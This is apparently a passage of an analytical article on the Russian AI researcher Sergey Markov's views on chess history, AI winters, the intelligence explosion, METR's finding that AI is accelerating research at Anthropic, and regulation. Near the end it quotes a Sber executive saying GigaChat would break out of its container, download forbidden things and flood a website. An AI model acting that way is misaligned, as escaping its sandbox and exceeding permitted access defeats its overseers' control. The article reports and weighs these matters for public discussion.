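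Roman Zhukov, another forum member, showed that this was unlikely. In the bulletin, Shura-Bura named two people who had helped, Igor Zadykhailo and V. P. Smilga. Zadykhailo also co-wrote a 1965 paper about chess programming done in 1961 and 1962. The paper treated the work of Georgy Adelson-Velsky, one of Kaissa's creators, as a separate project.

Markov tracked down the 1965 paper the same day and summarized it. The paper gives machine-code routines for the M-20, a Soviet computer, that convert a chess position into a table of pieces and squares. For each pair, the table records which of seven relations holds. For example, a piece may attack a square and be able to move there, or it may attack the square only through another piece in the way. Markov also corrected the forum's belief that Smilga was a programmer. Smilga was a physicist and science journalist, and is thanked in the paper for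 helping to work out what information a chess player needs.

Whittington suggested that Western embargoes must have held Soviet researchers back. Markov disagreed. He thought chess programmers in the two countries had almost equal access to computers in the 1950s and 1960s, because the Soviet Union had put large resources into catching up. In his view, the trouble came later, when the Soviet Union gave up its own designs to copy Western ones and so was unprepared for the age of personal computers.

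He supported this only with links to encyclopedia articles on the later Soviet machines. Kaissa's title fits his view, as does the scarcity of computer access in America. At IBM, Bernstein worked at night and had to take turns on the computer with the team developing the programming language FORTRAN. The complaint in the 1965 paper is about a different shortage: only small, isolated groups were working on chess, and only occasionally.

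### Were there AI winters?

Histories of AI often divide its past into "springs", when hopes and money were plentiful, and "winters", when both ran short. *Искусственный интеллект* (Storozhuk, 2021), an article in a Russian philosophy journal, describes two springs and a winter of stagnation.

Markov told Наука и инновации that he views this idea with some irony, because researchers were often very active in the periods now regarded as failures. His example is the 1970s, which many writers call a classic winter. He said the decade produced the first convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image and later led to the deep learning revolution. Machines also became much better at reading printed text. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built on MINOS, an earlier pattern-recognition project, and got leading results in speech recognition,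 understanding dialogue and controlling robots. Markov accepts the word "winter" only in the sense that society had turned its attention elsewhere.

Markov's examples are convincing evidence that research did not stop, and he could have added computer chess, which held its first world championship in 1974. They are weaker evidence of how much research there was, because he picked them knowing what came of them. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, usually counted as the first convolutional network, dates from the very end of the decade, and such networks became useful only years later. A shrinking field can still produce an idea that proves very important in the long run. Numbers of researchers, papers or doctorates would be a better test, but Markov gave none.

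Most people who speak of an AI winter mean a loss of money and confidence. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill harshly criticised the field's progress, and funding cuts followed. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency funded a large programme on speech understanding from 1971, with SRI among the participants, but did not fund a successor when it ended in 1976. Some of the work Markov cites as evidence against a winter therefore depended on funding that later stopped. Fukushima worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, so neither government's cuts affected him.

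So the 1970s could have been both a winter for funding, at least in some countries, and a productive decade for research. Markov partly acknowledged this in his concession about public attention. He did not discuss funding in the 1970s, though the interviewer next asked whether today's enormous investments might end in another period of stagnation.

Markov doesn't expect a new AI winter, because AI is already part of everyday products. Many people use chatbots daily, and anyone who searches the web, takes a photo with a modern smartphone or talks to a voice assistant relies on machine learning. He thought overvaluation and a market correction were possible and "probably even inevitable" in one area or another, but that progress as a whole was unlikely to stop. Later in the interview he called a new winter impossible.

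Everyday use is a good reason to expect that money will keep coming. The laboratories of the 1970s depended heavily on governments, which could lose patience, while a company with paying customers has its own income. But this doesn't show that a winter is "impossible", because investment could fall a long way while people went on using the products they already had. Someone who defines a winter as a collapse in investment might call that a winter, and Markov might call it a correction, even if they agreed about what had happened.

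He was also fairly cautious about the methods behind the boom. He said the simplest way to improve a model, adding data and computing power, could not go on for long because each addition would bring less. Computing power was growing faster than the supply of digitized text, so developers might soon run short of data. He expected them to get more out of the data they had, for instance by training on synthetic text, ordering the training material better, or teaching models to remove noise, as TEncDM does. He predicted that models would keep improving, with no sudden break.

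### Explaining AI to general readers

Markov explains technical points with everyday comparisons. To show why a language model benefits from other programs, he notes that a person could try to multiply two five-digit numbers in their head but would normally use pen and paper or a calculator. Developers now train models to use outside tools similarly. In response to worries about production without people, he notes that the camera did not end art. He expects people to keep setting the tasks and supervising the work.

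Markov's maths teacher used to tell the class that they wouldn't always have a calculator in their pocket, and now everybody does. Markov thinks universities that simply forbid students to use generative AI are making the same mistake, and that they should teach students to use it well. His own team still prefers to hire people with degrees, mainly because a degree suggests that they can persevere and think systematically. Members of the team help design and teach courses at SberUniversity, the bank's training centre.

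Asked which field AI would change most in the next three to five years, he chose robotics. He said a new type of model that handles language, vision and physical movement together had given developers their first view of a path to truly general-purpose robots. He was less certain about computer hardware, but thought conventional electronics was near the end of its development and quite different devices might replace it in 10 to 20 years. He hoped such a change would give Russia, which Western export controls now cut off from the best chips, a chance to earn a respectable place in AI.

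## What Markov says about AI risk and regulation

Markov expects AI models to keep improving, but not to escape the control of the people who build them. In his December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации, he said he regards popular fears about AI with great irony, whether they come from *The Terminator* or from forecasts of an uncontrollable superintelligence, but that such forecasts should still be taken seriously. He thought the real risks came from faulty systems that make decisions about ordinary people.

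### Can AI improve itself ever faster?

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did all such work better than people could design a still better machine, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a milder version. It notes that in some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

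Markov called the explosion unrealizable and "slightly unscientific fiction". In the interview he named several limits:

- **Bremermann's limit:** a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second.
- **The Margolus–Levitin theorem:** a system's energy sets a maximum to how many times a second it can change from one state to a fully distinct one.
- **Landauer's principle:** erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.
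- **Algorithmic complexity:** some problems need so many more steps as they grow that faster hardware hardly helps.
- **Energy:** power supply cannot grow as fast as the computing budgets for training large models.
- **Data:** developers may soon run short of text to train on.

From the first four, Markov concluded that nobody can increase a system's intellectual power to infinity. That is true, but an explosion would only have to go far beyond human ability, and the physical limits are far above that level. Markov himself pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts. Under Landauer's principle, a device with that much power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the device could do 7,000 times that many operations a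 second.

Algorithmic complexity is no better as a barrier, as Markov's own field of chess programming shows. Without pruning, a computer a thousand times as fast searches only about two plies deeper, and searching the whole game is infeasible. Engines still beat every human player because that takes much less than perfect play.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how quickly AI improves before reaching it. If an AI takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each successor does the same amount of work in half the time, the first ten redesigns take just under two years and produce an AI about a thousand times as fast as the original. A physical limit might stop the process there, but the explosion would already have happened.

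Now suppose each redesign takes twice as much work as the one before. The faster AI then needs a full year for each one, and progress is steady. If each takes three times as much work, progress slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and none of the physical limits is relevant to that.

AI experiments need energy and data, so limits on either are a reason to expect delays, though Markov did not argue that the delays would be permanent. He called energy an engineering limit that developers would probably overcome in time, perhaps with neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and may use orders of magnitude less power. For data, he suggested several remedies, including systems of several cooperating models.

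Some of his colleagues in Russian AI take self-improvement more seriously. A month before the interview, AI Alliance Russia, the association behind the MERA benchmark, published *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a forecast based on sessions with more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. The forecast lists AI systems that improve themselves without constant human control among the main developments in the field, and says this is speeding up progress. The alliance agrees with Markov about energy, which the forecast calls the main problem of AI today.

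### What METR found at Anthropic

Eleven months after the interview, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

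They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's main capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

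Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so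 two to three times the discoveries require four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

These numbers fit Markov's view that developers would find ways to improve their models besides adding data and computing power. His forecast of no sharp break has been less accurate, because a doubling of the pace within a year, caused mostly by AI, is the first step of the process he called unrealizable.

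This is still only the first step toward an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. METR measured one increase at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. AI might double the pace once and then hold it there. Cotra's reasoning shows that even holding it is hard, since AI has to help more and more just to make up for ideas getting harder to find. She nevertheless thinks a naive extrapolation, with each speed-up feeding the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

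In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues, much as Markov does, that engineers can now write and debug experiments in hours but still need computers, electricity and clean data to run them. Cotra's calculation partly allows for this by treating experiments as half of the research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Practical limits may still prevent an explosion, but they had not stopped the acceleration by October 2026. The evidence doesn't justify calling an explosion "unrealizable" or treating it as certain.

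### Errors that nobody can appeal

The risks Markov takes seriously do not depend on superintelligence. His first example is a finding by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, that face recognition worked worse for women and for people with dark skin. He blamed unbalanced training examples and warned that a large group of people could constantly have trouble paying for things or checking in at airports.

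Buolamwini's best-known study, written with Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested systems that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's, rather than identifying people. The three commercial products made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019, NIST, a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms that do identify people. The larger differences were in false matches, which some algorithms made 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Failures to recognize the right person, the problem Markov described, varied less. A false match can be much worse than a slow check-in. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph.

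Markov's second example is the British Post Office. Its Horizon accounting system, introduced in 1999, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the people running local branches had to cover them with their own money. Some lost their livelihoods or went to prison. Markov mentioned one confirmed suicide, but the public inquiry heard in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the software, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions that still stood in 2024.

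Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, so a law on AI would not have covered it. That supports Markov's case for regulating decisions rather than a technology. Horizon fits less well with his comparison of banks and courts. He said that a bank's automated refusal of a loan can affect someone's life as much as a court verdict, but that a court at least offers open evidence, a lawyer and a hearing for both sides. Many of the branch managers had all that in principle and still lost, because English courts presumed that computers worked properly and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A right of appeal gives little protection unless someone independent can examine the system.

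Markov's loan example is striking because he works for a bank. In it, a clerk mistypes a date of birth, the bank refuses the loan, and the customer can't find out why because the system is a trade secret. Markov somewhat overstated how helpless the customer is. Russia's personal data law restricts fully automated decisions and lets people object to them, and EU law has a similar rule. But these rights help little if the customer doesn't know what went wrong.

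He proposed transparent algorithms, checks on the data, and a system for appealing automated decisions. He also pointed to self-driving vehicles, which go through serious certification because they are dangerous. He wanted criteria that would rule out the possibility of error, but no statistical model can meet that standard, which is why appeals matter. Outside testing can also get results quickly. Within about seven months of Buolamwini and Gebru's study, all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

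### Is slowing down dangerous?

Markov also sees deliberately slowing AI as a risk. He said that risk managers are supposed to examine every scenario, but that people constantly talk about AI getting out of control and never about what might happen if society held it back.

Markov argues that in the 19th century, someone who wanted to destroy humanity had no means of doing it. Even exploding all the gunpowder in the world would probably not have caused a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons changed that, and biotechnology has added to the danger. People's ability to manage such power grows slowly, because biological evolution can't keep up, and culture and institutions can only partly compensate without better tools. He sees AI as such a tool, so he thinks holding it back would be a "collective lobotomy" that left humanity intellectually disarmed in many possible catastrophes. He compares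 stopping technical progress to braking sharply at enormous speed.

The strongest objection to this argument starts from Markov's own premise that technology is outgrowing people's ability to control it. If that is true, AI is part of the problem as well as a possible solution. The same model that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine could help someone else develop a pathogen. His nuclear example also supports the objection. He credited checks and balances, controls and safety rules with lowering the danger, and these restricted the technology rather than speeding up its development.

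People who want a slowdown also rarely ask to halt all AI. The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, until they had common safety protocols (T-Invariant, 2023). It warned of an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control (The Irish Times, 2023). Doctors and engineers could keep every tool they already had under such a pause, so it would be much less drastic than Markov's lobotomy comparison suggests.

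METR's findings make this case stronger than it was when he gave the interview. If AI progress doubles in speed, legislators and safety researchers have half as long to respond to each new level of capability. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next AI. Markov said humanity has no option to stop technical progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies in effect that only a few laboratories are doing this work, and that they could choose to stop or governments could stop them.

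Markov is right that delay has downsides and that an honest analysis must count them. A pause that only careful developers observed could also let careless ones get ahead. But he named no catastrophe that a delay of months or a few years would make likely, so he has not shown that slowing down is the more dangerous choice.

Opinion at Sber is also divided. In October 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, called the pace of AI development one of the greatest challenges and alarming, according to Prime's *Греф назвал темпы развития ИИ одним из самых больших "вызовов"* (2026). Two weeks earlier Anton Frolov, who heads the bank's work on generative AI, had blamed the PR departments of American companies for exaggerating the danger, according to Vesti's *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень выхода ИИ за рамки задач* (2026). But in the same remarks he said that GigaChat, too,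 would break out of its container, download things it shouldn't and flood a website with requests. He considered this manageable, like any other software defect.

### A law on matrix multiplication

Markov thinks a single law for all AI would be strange, because AI is used in many fields and each has its own problems. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, a kind of arithmetic on tables of numbers, and he said a "law for the regulation of matrix multiplication" sounds absurd. He admitted that the comparison wasn't exact.

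He argued similarly that if lawmakers had required the makers of Photoshop to prevent every illegal or offensive picture, the program would never have existed, and that anyone can draw such a picture with a pencil anyway. This is an argument against requiring perfect prevention, but not against narrower rules. Photoshop has blocked users from opening images of many banknotes since 2004, and the program still exists. Drawing with a pencil also takes time and skill, while someone with neither can use an image generator to produce thousands of convincing fakes.

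Markov distinguished four approaches to regulation. He described the American one as relying on recommendations and standards for particular fields, along with state laws. That description was broadly accurate in December 2025, although Colorado had already passed a single law covering automated decisions in lending, employment, housing and other fields.

Markov said that China sets out goals and principles in several separate acts, with practically no penalties except blocking a service whose owner fails to correct violations. This understates how strict the Chinese rules are. The 2023 measures on generative AI, one of his two examples, refer to penalties in other laws, including large fines for misusing personal data. They also require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, so in practice many chatbots need official clearance before public release.

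He was harshest about the EU's AI Act, which he called "a gigantic document" of several hundred pages. He said large language models would never appear if their creators met all its requirements. The act is 144 pages long in the EU's Official Journal. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

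These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers, including the French company Mistral, have continued to release them in Europe. Markov said Mistral benefits from special exceptions, but the text contains none for Mistral or for European companies in general. It exempts many open models from some of the paperwork, including those from foreign developers. Markov suspected that the EU wanted "everything for our own, and the law for the rest". France did press for lighter rules on such models in 2023, and the 10²⁵ threshold mostly affects American companies, but only because they train most of the largest models.

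His complaint that the act was half-baked is fairer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on most high-risk uses by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

But those rules contain much of what Markov wanted. They treat scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and require automatic record-keeping, human oversight and checks for bias in the training data. Someone refused a loan could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Most of the act regulates uses like this, so the matrix comparison doesn't fit it. The comparison fits the rule on the largest models better, because its threshold is a count of arithmetic operations, most of them in matrix multiplications.

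Markov favoured Russia's approach, which he described as similar to America's but with a large role for self-regulation. Members of the AI Alliance commit to common standards. He suggested that self-regulating bodies accredited by the state could approve standards and eventually issue licences in fields that need stricter control. Industry experts can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, and they usually understand the technology better.

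Sber could gain a lot from this arrangement. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, chairs the alliance's supervisory board, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). If the alliance issued licences, he would head the board of a body that licensed both Sber and its competitors. The interviewer had asked about a model AI law for Russia and Belarus, which would also bind Sber, Markov's employer.

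His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic's case illustrates a weakness of self-regulation. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that in the private version of the same report, the company called a speed-up of more than two plausible. The public learned of the difference because METR had seen both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The Post Office branch managers, whose story Markov told as a warning, spent years asking for that kind of outside check on Horizon.
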